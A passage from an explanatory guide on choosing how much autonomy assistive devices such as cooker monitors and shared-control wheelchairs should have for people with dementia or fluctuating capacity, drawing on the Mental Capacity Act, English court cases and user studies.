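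Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. The committee regards functional tests of capacity as discriminatory. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite significant efforts, it says decisions should be based on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

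The committee's concern about unequal treatment is reasonable. A cook with dementia who wants to switch off a smoke alarm may have to justify himself to the relative who wants to overrule him, while nobody tests a healthy cook's reasoning before letting him do the same. The Act also leaves best interests undefined, so a cautious decision-maker can give safety so much weight that the person's wishes rarely change the result.

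Critics of the committee reply that support sometimes fails. A person may be unable to express any preference, or may hold two that conflict, such as wanting to cook alone and wanting to avoid a fire. Someone else then has to choose which preference to follow, and that is an exercise of power even if it is called interpretation. The label may even hide that power, since a daughter who says she is interpreting her father's wishes is harder to challenge than one who says she is deciding for him.

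For most settings, the two approaches require the same work. The installer shows the father a real shut-off, lets him restore the heat himself, and asks again in words he uses. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections* suggests comfortable surroundings and an expert who can help the person express their views. The approaches differ when the father cannot weigh the danger but still firmly refuses the shut-off, as he would have done all his life. Under the Act, a decision-maker must give his refusal weight but may override it. The committee's view is that his will should prevail, which is hard to accept if other people sleep upstairs. The convention is not part of domestic law, so an installer in England or Wales has to follow the Act. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation.

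### The 2026 ruling on confinement

Some settings limit where a person can go, for example by locking the front door at night or stopping a wheelchair at the garden gate. Combined with other restrictions, they may deprive the person of liberty, which under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a lawful procedure and access to a court. From 2014, courts applied the "acid test" from the *Cheshire West* case, which was whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) explains that it made almost no difference whether the person seemed content, and no difference why others were confining them. Requests to authorise such arrangements rose from 13,700 in the year before the judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24.

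On 2 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026), the new definition took effect immediately across the United Kingdom. Any guidance for installers that still relies on the acid test is out of date. The five principles and the four abilities still apply.

In a later case described by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, Judge Burrows held that twin sisters in supervised care were not deprived of their liberty. He pointed to the relatively normal setting, the protective purpose of the restrictions and the absence of any apparent objection. *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026), from Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, describes another case, in which a person's objections to a curfew counted strongly towards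 a finding that they were deprived of liberty.

A person's protests about a locked door therefore carry more legal weight than they did under the acid test, and whoever configures the lock should record those protests. But a person who has given up protesting, or never could, may lose the protection of a court. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities were alarmed by the ruling.

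Most device settings fall well short of confinement, and Judge Burrows also considered what protects people under these lesser restrictions. A lawyer in the twins' case argued that somebody independent of the state should check the restrictions, because the local authority both imposed them and judged whether they were still proportionate. The judge rejected this, finding that the Mental Capacity Act and the Care Act 2014 already provide for participation, regular reviews of care plans and independent advocacy. His reasoning depends on reviewers knowing about the restriction, and they can easily miss the monitor's level or the wheelchair's speed limit if nobody has written it into the care plan.

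### What people say when asked

*Informal carers' experience of assistive technology use in dementia care at home* (Sriram, Jenkinson and Peters, 2019) reviewed 56 publications covering 2,016 carers. Carers put the physical safety of people with dementia, and their ability to stay in the community, above their privacy and autonomy, and often saw no ethical dilemma where safety was at stake. They also agreed that people with dementia should be involved as much as possible in choosing and using devices. The studies reached no conclusion about who should have the power to start or stop using a device.

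People with dementia differ on whether they want more independence. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany about imagined devices, including a bracelet that tracks its wearer. Some caregivers would restrict privacy for safety, while some people with dementia would accept less safety for privacy or independence. Others with dementia did not want more independence because they feared accidents or getting lost. A caregiver can therefore be wrong to assume either that the user wants more freedom or that they don't.

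Opinions also depended on how much control the device would have. Many interviewees rejected a dressing aid whose instructions or choice of clothes nobody could change, but some accepted one that suggested an order for putting clothes on. One caregiver thought a man might take a suggestion from a clothes hanger more readily than from the person looking after him. This is a reason to consider a device's suggestion before a relative's instruction, though the caregiver was guessing about a device that neither of them had used.

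For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people in a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. The group included five residents, along with caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Residents wanted a say in which services they used, such as having the reminder without the escort.

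The agreement did not extend to the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, but a caregiver said that safety should come first because some residents cannot judge the danger. That may be true of some residents, but the capacity test examines such claims one person and one decision at a time, so it would not justify locking the escort setting for everyone on the corridor.

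Older people and carers in Switzerland also wanted users to set limits on a robot's actions. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 27 older people, 17 family caregivers and 23 professionals. All three groups accepted that the family or the care team could decide for a person with dementia who lacked legal competence, after explaining what the device was for. Family caregivers saw a greater risk of losing control with sensors built into the home than with robots, because a user can put a robot away more easily than a camera on the wall.

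Palmdorf and colleagues' interviews suggest that there may be no single decision-maker in practice, and the researchers describe the decision as a product of the whole care network. As people's memory got worse, they handed more responsibility for household technology to their partners. The researchers often could not tell whether an opinion had started with the person or the partner, partly because all but one of the eight people with dementia interviewed at home chose to have their partner present. An installer who only meets the couple together will have the same difficulty, and should arrange at least a few minutes with the user alone.

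These studies are better evidence of what people worry about than of how they would divide permissions. Most interviewees were judging devices they had never lived with. Most of those with dementia had a mild or early form, so the interviews included few of the people for whom others are most likely to decide.

### When the user and the caregiver disagree

Suppose the father wants the monitor to ask before acting, but his daughter wants it to act without asking. If he has the capacity to make that decision, his choice stands, and the installer should not give her a password that lets her reverse it. She can still argue with him, offer to replace a ruined stew, or decline to answer the alarms.

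The two may also be worried about different things, he about losing his dinner and she about what happens when he is asleep. A monitor that first turns the heat down and sounds a louder alarm might satisfy both. If he lacks capacity, the Act requires his decision-maker to consider a less restrictive option like this one. If they agree to try it for a month, they should write down beforehand what would count as a failure, or each will remember the incidents that suit their case.

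If they still disagree, East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists informal meetings, which may include an advocate, and complaints procedures as options. The Court of Protection can settle a serious dispute about capacity or best interests. Independent advocates under the Act must take part in decisions about serious medical treatment or a long change of accommodation when the person has nobody else to represent them. The father is not guaranteed one of these advocates for a decision about a cooker setting. He may qualify for an advocate under the Care Act if he would have substantial difficulty taking part in his care planning.

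Silence is poor evidence that a disagreement is over. Langmann notes that older people may become passive about technology under pressure from others, and that observers can mistake this passivity for acceptance. A father might stop complaining about the monitor because he has accepted it or because he no longer cooks.

### Changes the user does not know about

A phone app lets a caregiver change a setting from another town, and a manufacturer can change it across a whole product line with a software update. A professional caregiver in Wangmo and colleagues' study distinguished sharply between knowing about a camera in the kitchen and finding out afterwards that someone had been watching. The same distinction applies to a monitor that acts without asking when its user believes it will ask.

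Changing the level secretly is dangerous whether it goes up or down. If the daughter raises it to "act" without telling her father, he may think the cooker is faulty when it goes cold, and buy a camping stove that nothing monitors. If she lowers it to "ask" because he keeps complaining about cold stews, he may doze off believing the system will cut the power.

A relative has no authority to change the setting secretly if the user has capacity, even with good intentions. The duty to involve the user still applies if they lack capacity, so a decision-maker needs a specific reason for secrecy, such as the user becoming severely distressed at each explanation, and should record that reason. Expecting the user to refuse is not such a reason, because the decision-maker has to consider the user's wishes, including a refusal.

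The installer can make secret changes difficult from the start. Each person should have a separate login, since a shared password makes it impossible to tell who changed what. A remote change to how far the device may act should wait until the user has accepted it at the device, or until a substitute decision-maker with authority over that step has confirmed it. Manufacturers' updates should wait for the same approval. An update that shortens the countdown from 60 seconds to 20 may leave the monitor at the same level, but a cook who needs 40 seconds to reach the button can no longer veto the monitor's action in time.

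## When ability changes from hour to hour

Pain, tiredness, medication and confusion can change what a person can do within a day. A cook who accepts a new setting at breakfast may be unable to follow the monitor's questions by supper. A level of autonomy chosen when the person is doing well may therefore give too little help later in the day.

Residents of three care homes in British Columbia described this problem to researchers who were testing ways of sharing control of a powered wheelchair. The ten residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues (2014), in *Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults*, set out the three modes that the residents tried:

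- In the stopping mode, the chair slowed down within about 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped within about 30. The resident then had to find a way round.
- In the steering mode, the chair turned away from the obstacle and usually kept moving.
- In the automatic mode, the chair drove the whole route, and the resident could only stop it.

A researcher, not software, made these decisions. The researcher stood out of the way, watched for obstacles and overrode the resident's joystick with a games controller. The team explained this before each session, but several residents still talked as if the chair were acting by itself.

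Each resident did five tasks, including entering a lift, parking under a table and driving along a corridor. They did each task three times in each mode, for a total of 45 trials per person. After each task they ranked the modes, which gave 50 rankings for every pair of modes.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
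| Steering or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

In a statistical model of all the rankings, the odds of choosing the steering mode were 2.14 times those of choosing the stopping mode and 1.79 times those of choosing the automatic mode, and both results were statistically significant. The preference for steering over stopping is convincing, but the preference over automatic driving is less certain. If people had no preference between steering and automatic driving, a split of 26 to 17 or wider would still occur about 22% of the time. The 50 rankings also came from only ten people, and each person's five answers may have been similar.

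For an installer, the differences between residents and between occasions matter more than the average. One man with Parkinson's disease said that when his symptoms made movement difficult, he had no choice but to let the chair drive him to the dining room, "But in other times, I want to do it myself." A woman said she would use the automatic mode when she was tired or sore, and another would have used it all day.

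Two residents who became anxious in the automatic mode preferred to keep some control. Mitchell and colleagues likewise reported that the more anxious or confused drivers in an earlier trial with six residents wanted more direct control of the chair. Setting a chair to take over whenever its driver seems anxious could therefore make the anxiety worse. One of the first two residents had suggested that a chair should take over for nervous drivers, so what users recommend in general may not match what they want in the moment.

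The study supports offering more than one level, but it did not test any way of switching between levels. The researchers chose the mode for each trial. Two researchers were always nearby, which may have made the residents feel safer than they would have alone.

### Four ways to change the level

A user, a caregiver, a schedule or the system itself can change the level. Each method depends on something different going right.

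| What changes the level | When it works best | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user can feel the change coming | The user does not notice, or cannot work the switch |
| A caregiver | The change is visible and somebody is there | Nobody is there, or two caregivers judge differently |
| A schedule | Good and bad hours follow a regular pattern | A late tablet or a poor night shifts the pattern |
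| Measured performance | The change shows quickly in what the user does | The system mistakes a choice or a hard task for a loss of ability |

The man with Parkinson's disease could probably switch for himself, because he knew when his symptoms had returned. But he would need a control he could still work at that moment. If asking for help takes a precise tap on a small screen, he won't be able to ask when his hands fail him. Asking for more help should therefore take less skill than driving without it.

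A caregiver may notice a change that the user misses, such as that he has started putting empty pans on the heat when he cooks, but the caregiver has to be present to see it. A caregiver who arrives at nine in the evening and did not see the user at noon also has little to compare his behavior with.

If a wheelchair driver's symptoms usually return in the hour before his four o'clock tablet, the chair could follow a schedule and offer automatic driving first from three o'clock. Everyone would know what to expect, and the chair would not need to measure anything. But if he takes his midday tablet an hour late, his symptoms may return later than the schedule assumes. Timing the schedule from when he opens his tablet dispenser would help, although opening it does not prove that he swallowed the tablet.

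A system that follows a schedule is still adaptable, because a person sets the schedule in advance. An adaptive system can react when the user is alone and has a bad hour that nobody expected, which the other methods cannot reliably do.

An installer can combine the methods. For the man with Parkinson's disease, a schedule could set the usual level for each part of the day, and he could adjust it within the agreed range. If the chair detected unusually poor driving, it could offer more help and let him decide whether to accept it. Leaving that decision to the user would not suit someone whose bad hours affect their judgement as well as their hands.

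### A wheelchair that scores its driver

In 2011, Urdiales and colleagues described a shared-control wheelchair that adapts continuously. It weights the driver's commands and its own by how safe, smooth and direct the driving of each is. The weighting depends on the driver's average past performance as well as current performance.

Suppose that, in a simplified version of the weighting, each command gets three scores from 0 to 1, the chair averages them, and each party's share of control is proportional to its average. The machine's average stays at 0.8.

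| What the driver is doing | Safety | Smoothness | Directness | Average | Driver's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving as usual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 47% |
| Driving with a tremor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Going out of the way to greet a friend | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 38% |

The driver loses a little control because of the tremor, as the designer intends, but loses more by going to see a friend, because the chair scores a detour from the direct route as poor driving. Letting the driver change the destination fixes this, because the chair then measures directness towards the place where the driver wants to go. One man in the British Columbia study wanted to be able to change his destination on the way.

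Including the past average makes the share steadier. If the chair gives equal weight to the driver's usual 0.7 and the current 0.6, the share during a tremor falls only to 45%. But including the past average also delays the chair's response to a sudden lapse and, after a long bad spell, the return of control.

Urdiales and colleagues tested their wheelchair with 30 hospital in-patients who had varied physical disabilities and moderate to severe cognitive impairment. With shared control, the patients drove about equally well despite their different abilities. This is good for people who would otherwise not drive at all, but a therapist who looks only at the chair's path could miss a decline in the person's own driving. The chair should therefore keep a separate record of the driver's own commands.

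A later version of the system predicted how well someone would drive from records of 70 people in similar situations, ten of whom were hospital staff. In a test with 17 people with physical and cognitive disabilities, the system made up for skills they lacked and improved their use of the skills they still had. Other people's records are useful before a chair has much data about its own driver, but they are a poor basis for predicting how that driver will perform during a bad hour.

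### What performance cannot reveal

Driving skill and decision-making capacity are separate abilities. A man with a severe tremor may hit every door frame and still understand exactly what he is risking, while another may steer perfectly with no idea where he is going. An impending collision may be a good reason to slow the wheelchair, but it is not evidence that the driver cannot choose a destination.

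Even as a measure of ability, a performance score will often be wrong if bad hours are rare. Suppose a driver has real difficulty during one hour in ten. The chair detects 80% of those hours, but it also raises an alert in 20% of the good hours, perhaps because the corridor is crowded. In 100 hours it would produce 8 correct alerts and 18 false ones. If it raised its level of autonomy after each alert, the driver would lose control in good hours more than twice as often as in bad ones.

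Poor judgement can also be hard to notice, which is a problem for every method that relies on somebody noticing it. In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (2019), Mr Justice Newton considered a woman of 64 with diabetes and a personality disorder. At times her emotions overwhelmed her and she could not weigh information about her treatment. A psychologist said that she did not recognise these episodes and might be in one even when she seemed calm. Neither she nor her carers could have changed a device's autonomy setting at the right moment, and a sensor that looked for agitation would have missed the quiet episodes.

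Some people know that their judgement is unreliable. A resident in the British Columbia study, who was often confused and disoriented, said this about herself and liked the stopping mode because it monitored what she was doing. An installer can therefore ask users when their judgement is unreliable before assuming that they don't know.

A quick question at the time is less reliable. Mr Justice Cobb, in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (2025), described a woman with a mild intellectual disability who had learned to use words such as "risk" and "vulnerability" in the right places but could not explain what she meant when social workers asked. Similarly, if a cooker monitor asks each evening whether the cook understands that the pan will stay hot, a yes may not show that they do. A person who asks the cook what is on the hob and what happens next will learn more.

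Ability is also hard to measure while the machine is helping, because the help changes the driver's performance. In the automatic mode of the British Columbia chair, the resident did no steering, so the chair would have had no new evidence that the resident could drive again. In the stopping mode, a driver who steered straight at a wall would still have a record free of collisions. If the software were set to treat that record as good driving and reduce the help, the driver would hit the next wall.

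An occasional trial with less help gives better evidence, as long as it is safe. The earlier trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe compared collisions in a polystyrene foam maze with and without the stopping system. All six residents had fewer frontal collisions with the system. The researchers also noticed that people were less afraid of hitting soft obstacles, so a driver who is careless in a foam maze may be more careful near a real table. A therapist should allow for that before using the result to justify more help.

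### Keeping the level from flickering or sticking

An adaptive system that reacts to every small change will keep switching between levels of help. Suppose a chair scores its driver once a minute, gives more help when the score is below 0.6 and takes it away when the score is above 0.6. If the driver's real ability stays at 0.6 but individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chair would change its level of help about 30 times an hour.

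Separate thresholds for raising and lowering the level prevent most of this. If the chair adds help only below 0.5 and removes it only above 0.7, the same variation causes one or two changes an hour. Mitchell and colleagues applied the same principle to distance. In their steering mode, the operator took control when an obstacle was less than one foot away and kept it until the obstacle was about two feet away. With a single limit of one foot, a chair moving along a wall could have passed control back and forth continually.

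Frequent changes are especially hard for someone with a poor memory, because the same movement can have different effects at different levels of autonomy. Pulling back on the joystick stopped the British Columbia chair in automatic mode but reversed it in the other modes. A driver who did not know the mode had changed could go backwards while trying to stop. Mitchell and colleagues also found it difficult to return control to the residents after the machine had taken over.

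Separate thresholds for increasing and reducing help can leave a driver with extra help after they have recovered. Suppose the driver has a bad hour, the score falls to 0.4, and the chair gives more help. By the next morning the score is back to its usual 0.6, but the chair will not reduce the help until the score is above 0.7. If the chair also averages ten scores before deciding, chance variation will almost never raise the average that high, so the driver would keep the extra help indefinitely.

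An expiry time solves the problem of frequent switching. The chair could raise the level for an hour and then return to the usual one, unless there was still evidence that the driver needed more help. The installer can base the time on how long the driver's bad spells last. If they usually last 40 minutes, an hour is a reasonable start. If a spell lasted longer, the chair would just raise the level again. An expiry time of five minutes would bring back the frequent switching.

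When a temporary increase in help expires, the change must not create a danger. A wheelchair should not return the steering to someone halfway through a doorway, and a cooker monitor should not go back to asking before it acts while an unattended pan is on the heat. The change can wait until the wheelchair has stopped or the hob is off. A temporary reduction in help should also expire. If a paid carer pauses the monitor to cook lunch and forgets to restart it, the monitor should return to its usual level of help by itself.

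These delays should not apply to an immediate hazard. A wheelchair that is about to hit a person has to brake at once, even if it needs ten minutes of evidence before changing its autonomy level for the rest of the afternoon. The braking limit can stay the same at every level, like the force limit on a feeding robot.

The user also needs notice of each change, ideally before it takes effect. The notice should state what the device will do and for how long, as in "I will steer for the next hour." The right form varies between users. One resident in the British Columbia study grew tired of the chair's spoken messages, while another thought that people with memory problems might need continual reminders. A caregiver may need the notice too, but telling the caregiver does not replace telling the user.

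### Fluctuating capacity in the English courts

The methods so far deal with changes in what a person can do, but the ability to decide can also come and go. A single decision can often wait until the person is able to make it. Decisions that come up repeatedly and without warning are harder, and judges have dealt with them in two main ways.

One approach is to take a longer view of the person's capacity, as happened in the diabetes case. A first judge held in 2018 that the woman's capacity to manage her diabetes fluctuated. Newton reconsidered the question in 2019 and treated managing the illness as one large decision, because her diet, blood tests, insulin and hospital visits depended on one another. She could not make that decision, even if she could sometimes make a smaller decision within it. The psychologist illustrated the problem by asking whether somebody who managed nine tenths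 of the small decisions would have the capacity to manage the illness.

The Official Solicitor, who represented the woman, objected that this approach could take away choices a person is able to make. The lawyers proposed separate groups of decisions about diet, testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton rejected this in her case but declined to lay down a rule for other people or illnesses.

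Sir Mark Hedley took a similar approach later in 2019, in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK*. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity*, the case concerned a young man who might well have capacity when relaxed but could lose it when anxious. Hedley distinguished isolated decisions, such as making a will, from managing one's affairs, which is continuous and can bring unpredictable, urgent demands. For the latter, he took what lawyers call a longitudinal view, under which the man lacked capacity overall.

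The man's wishes still counted under that view. Hedley held that they should carry more weight the closer he was to having capacity when a decision arose. Because he might regain capacity, any decision made for him "must not be beyond change".

This is not the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling on confinement that the Supreme Court has since overruled, although the same council was involved.

The other approach is to declare in advance what carers may do when capacity lapses. Cobb did this in *Wakefield v DN* (2019) for an autistic man who had capacity except during what the court called "meltdowns". The order let his carers follow an agreed plan, using the minimum measures necessary, when they reasonably believed he was having a meltdown. In 2024, Mrs Justice Theis approved an advance order in *Oldham v KZ* because the man's carers could clearly tell when he was likely to lose capacity.

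In *A Local Authority v PG & Ors* (2023), Mrs Justice Lieven had to choose between the two approaches and held that neither was generally better. The woman, who was autistic and had an intellectual disability, could weigh risks when calm but often not when anxious. She approached strangers and sometimes tried to get into their cars. Lieven took the longitudinal view because care workers would have found an advance order almost impossible to apply. They would have had to judge the woman's capacity from moment to moment, and might have reached different answers depending on how much of an episode each had seen. Lieven also told the care workers to protect the woman's autonomy as far as possible and interfere only as much as her safety required.

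The same judgment describes how assessors can be misled. A professional usually meets the person at a calm, arranged appointment, but the person has to make the difficult decision later, on a busy street. Similarly, an installer who tests a cook's understanding at eleven in the morning may wrongly assume that the cook will understand just as well at nine at night.

Lock, in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*, questions whether the longitudinal view is consistent with an Act that tests capacity when the decision has to be made. The objection is strong on the wording of the Act, since the longitudinal view can classify someone as lacking capacity at a moment when they can decide perfectly well. The courts answer that, in practice, a rule that depends on telling good moments from bad ones will not protect the person if nobody can tell them apart.

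Later cases have kept both approaches. Theis confirmed in *Leicestershire County Council v P* (2024) that courts can make advance declarations, but declined to make one. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipatory declarations and supporting P in her wish to protect herself* quotes her conditions. The evidence must show clearly when the person may lose capacity and what decisions carers would then face, and the court must consider whether they could manage without a declaration. P's episodes were infrequent, and Theis preferred carers to decide at the time with up-to-date information.

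In the Calderdale case, Cobb took the longitudinal view of the woman's decisions about where to live and what care to accept. Her lawyers had argued that she had capacity as long as a compulsory support plan was in place. Cobb answered that decisions she could make only under continuous, compulsory restrictions lacked the independence that capacity requires. A wheelchair user who drives well only while the machine is steering is in a similar position, but the parallel is limited because someone who freely accepts steering help can still choose where to go.

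A case from the same year shows the opposite error. In *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors* (2025), Ms Justice Henke dismissed a council's application after an expert's evidence showed that an 18-year-old woman had capacity. By then, the woman had spent about a year under interim orders that allowed locked doors and constant supervision, partly because the expert's report was delayed by four months. Henke also refused to make an advance declaration, because the evidence did not show clearly enough when the woman might lose capacity.

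### Taking the long view of a setting

These cases involved decisions about homes, medical care and contact with other people, not devices, so applying them to a cooker monitor means reasoning by analogy. The first step is to separate choosing the monitor's level of autonomy from responding to the monitor.

The father with the cooker monitor can wait until he is at his best to choose its usual level, as he could with making a will. Answering the monitor at nine in the evening is different, because he has to do it repeatedly and at short notice. He may have the capacity to choose the level in the morning even if he often cannot weigh the danger of a hot pan at night. If he decides on a good morning that the monitor should ask him before acting until supper and act without asking after that, his own decision applies during the hours when his ability is poor, and nobody needs to decide for him.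 How to record such a choice and what to do if he later objects are separate problems.

If he cannot make that choice even at his best, or keeps reversing it in the evenings, the approach depends on the pattern of his bad hours.

| Pattern | Nearest approach in the courts | Possible setting for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Rare episodes that a carer can recognise | Decide at the time | His usual level, which a carer may raise for one evening |
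| Frequent episodes with clear signs or triggers | Agree a plan in advance | A higher level that starts with a stated trigger and then expires |
| Frequent episodes that nobody can predict or recognise | Take the longitudinal view | One protective level all day, with a date for review |

When episodes are rare, a carer can usually help without a court order because the Act protects everyday care. An alert from the monitor could prompt a carer to check on the father, but it would not by itself show that he lacked capacity. If the carer raises the level, it should return to normal by the next morning.

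A plan agreed in advance needs a trigger that a stranger could apply. "When he is confused" would leave each carer to decide what counts as confusion. "After eight in the evening, or when he cannot say what is on the hob" is better, because the monitor can apply the first part and a new carer can check the second. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's second article titled *Fluctuating capacity*, on Lieven's judgment, similarly says that advance declarations work in practice only for an obvious single event or for clear external triggers.

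Care workers like those in Lieven's case can tire or disagree with one another, but a timer applies the same rule every evening. An hour-by-hour arrangement could therefore work for a monitor where it would not for staff, provided the person's ability changes at regular times. It would not help the woman with diabetes, whose episodes gave no reliable sign.

Under the longitudinal view, someone with authority to decide for the father would then choose one protective level and leave it in place all day. He would lose control even in his good hours. If he can manage nine evenings in ten, the monitor will override him on those nine to protect him on the tenth. That may be justified for a gas hob in a block of flats, where one mistake could kill the neighbours, but it is much harder to justify for a kettle that switches itself off.

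Even then, the view should cover only decisions that depend on one another. Newton combined food, tests and insulin because each affected the others. Answering the monitor's questions and restoring the heat may also belong together, since both require the father to understand why the pan is dangerous, but choosing what to cook doesn't require that. A wheelchair user who cannot judge distances in the afternoon may still be able to choose between the garden and the dining room, so a chair that gives more help with steering should still let the user choose the destination.

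Hedley's condition that a decision must stay open to change also applies to how the installer sets up the system. A protective level should be possible to undo without a factory reset, and the father should still be able to express a preference, such as asking for the heat back. If he objects on a morning when he is thinking clearly, the decision-maker should treat that as a reason to reassess him, because his objection then carries more weight than it would during a bad evening.

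A review date protects him if his condition improves or if the first assessment was wrong, as in the Darlington case. In *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor* (2026), a psychiatrist recommended reassessing a woman's capacity after six months of therapy and support. For a cooker monitor, the first review could come much sooner, since a month of evenings may show whether the bad hours follow a pattern. If they do, a level that applies only during those hours can replace the all-day one.

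## Recording choices before capacity is lost

Someone with early dementia can write down now how far a device, such as a cooker monitor, may act without asking in two years' time. This is an advance statement, a record of what a person would want if they later lost the capacity to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act makes some advance refusals of medical treatment binding. A statement about a cooker monitor is not binding, but whoever later decides for the person must consider it.

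Without a record, relatives have to guess what the person would have chosen, and their guesses may favour monitoring. *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place* (Berridge, 2024) describes a study of older people and their adult children. Whenever a parent and child disagreed about location tracking, motion sensors or web cameras, the child was the one in favour. All the children also underestimated how well their parents could understand what the devices did. Professionals are often unsure too. In an informal survey of investigators who protect vulnerable adults in Washington State, about three-quarters said they didn't know what to recommend when someone lacked the capacity to consent to a monitoring device.

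### Let's Talk Tech

Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, describe a web application called Let's Talk Tech. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease completes it at home with their care partner (their main supporter), and no professional needs to be present. The researchers modelled it on tools that help people plan their future medical care.

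The application has four modules, on location tracking outside the home, activity sensors inside it, web cameras, and companion robots that talk. Each module follows the same steps:

1. The pair read or listen to a description of the technology.
2. They discuss how they feel about it.
3. They see its main benefits and risks, and the person with dementia picks out the ones that matter most to them.
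4. The person records whether they would want the technology, and on what conditions.
5. The person records their views on alternatives, so that refusing a camera does not look like refusing all help.

General questions about control follow the modules. The application then produces a summary of the person's choices, which the pair can reopen and edit. Berridge reports how the 29 people with Alzheimer's disease in the first study answered four of the control questions (one person skipped the first question).

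| What the person wants | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring them | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology if they become uncomfortable with it | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To be able to pause a technology for privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To be asked again in case their feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

Choices about the technologies themselves varied more. Of the 16 people whose answers Berridge lists, 11 said yes to location tracking, three to web cameras and three to a companion robot. About a fifth of all their answers were "unsure". A relative therefore cannot assume that someone who agreed to a tracker would also agree to a camera, and an installer should not treat "unsure" as permission.

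### What the feasibility study found

The researchers invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease from among the volunteers at a university research centre. Thirty-three enrolled with their care partners, and 29 pairs finished. All but one were couples, and the people with dementia were aged 59 to 82. Each participant filled in a questionnaire, used the application with their partner, and then rated it and gave an interview an average of four days later.

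Every pair completed all four modules, and only two pairs needed a second sitting. Among those who rated the application, 27 of 29 care partners and 20 of 24 people with dementia found it helpful or extremely helpful. About half the pairs felt some discomfort, for example because the questions raised worries about becoming a burden. All said the conversation was worth it.

These results show that people with mild Alzheimer's disease can record such choices and that most find it useful. The participants were volunteers who each received $150, and care partners had ruled out 11 other invited people because their dementia was too advanced. Each pair completed the application once, so the study did not measure whether people would make the same choices a month later. Some people with dementia could not rate the application because they did not remember it well enough. A person may therefore fail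 to recognise their own statement within days, and a short video of them explaining the choice could help.

Participants from 12 pairs wanted more scenarios about the future. These scenarios matter most for a device that will take on more as the person declines, and they are also the hardest to write. Berridge and colleagues point out that people are poor at imagining themselves in future situations, and that Alzheimer's disease makes abstract thinking harder.

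The same study tested what care partners had learned about the other person's preferences. Berridge reports that their accuracy improved by 30.5%. They also felt significantly more prepared to make decisions, according to *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022). The study had no comparison group, and care partners should know the preferences they have just helped someone record. A harder test would check whether they still know and act on those preferences several years later.

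### Later versions and a trial

Participants wanted to share their choices with other relatives to prevent family conflict. Berridge (2024) reports in *Let's Talk Tech* that a later version lets the person send the summary electronically. For *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (2025), Berridge and colleagues asked 15 more pairs and 32 clinicians about sharing the summary. Ten care partners wanted to send it to family members and eight to clinicians. Thirty of the clinicians wanted to receive it, most through the electronic health record. Sharing it with family and clinicians would still leave out the installer, who has to turn the choice into a setting.

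A randomised trial, registered as *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, compares 60 pairs who use the application with 60 who receive usual care. The trial-listing site Syfrah (2025) gives April 2026 as the planned completion date. The main measures include how prepared care partners feel and whether they intend to honour the person's preferences. The researchers ask about that intention two weeks after the start, when few care partners will have had to act on it despite the person's protests.

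### From a written wish to a setting

Let's Talk Tech mainly records whether a person accepts a technology and on what conditions. A record used to set a device's initiative level also has to specify what the device may do and when.

Suppose the father with the cooker monitor writes, "When I'm no longer safe with the cooker, let it take care of things, but don't let it boss me about." His family would understand this, but an installer could not carry it out. The table lists the vague parts and the answers he might give when the installer asks about them.

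| His words | Why they are too vague | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| "no longer safe" | They name no event, and nobody to judge it | "If I keep forgetting pans, and the therapist agrees" |
| "the cooker" | It has a hob and an oven | "Just the hob" |
| "take care of things" | This could mean turning the heat down, cutting the power or phoning his daughter | "Switch it off, but give me a minute to get there" |
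| "don't let it boss me about" | He could mean the questions, the voice or the loss of control | "You know what I mean" |

The last answer does not translate into a setting. The installer should keep the father's exact words in the record to guide anyone who later has to make a decision he did not foresee. The other answers are enough to fill in five entries.

| Entry | What can go wrong without it | The father's record |
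|---|---|---|
| Step | People stretch a yes to one action to cover others | Cutting the power to the hob after ten minutes of high heat with no movement in the kitchen |
| Permitted level | The monitor does less than he wanted, or more | For now, ask first and treat silence as a no. After the trigger, announce a one-minute countdown, then cut the power |
| Trigger | The higher level starts too early or never | Three forgotten pans in a calendar month |
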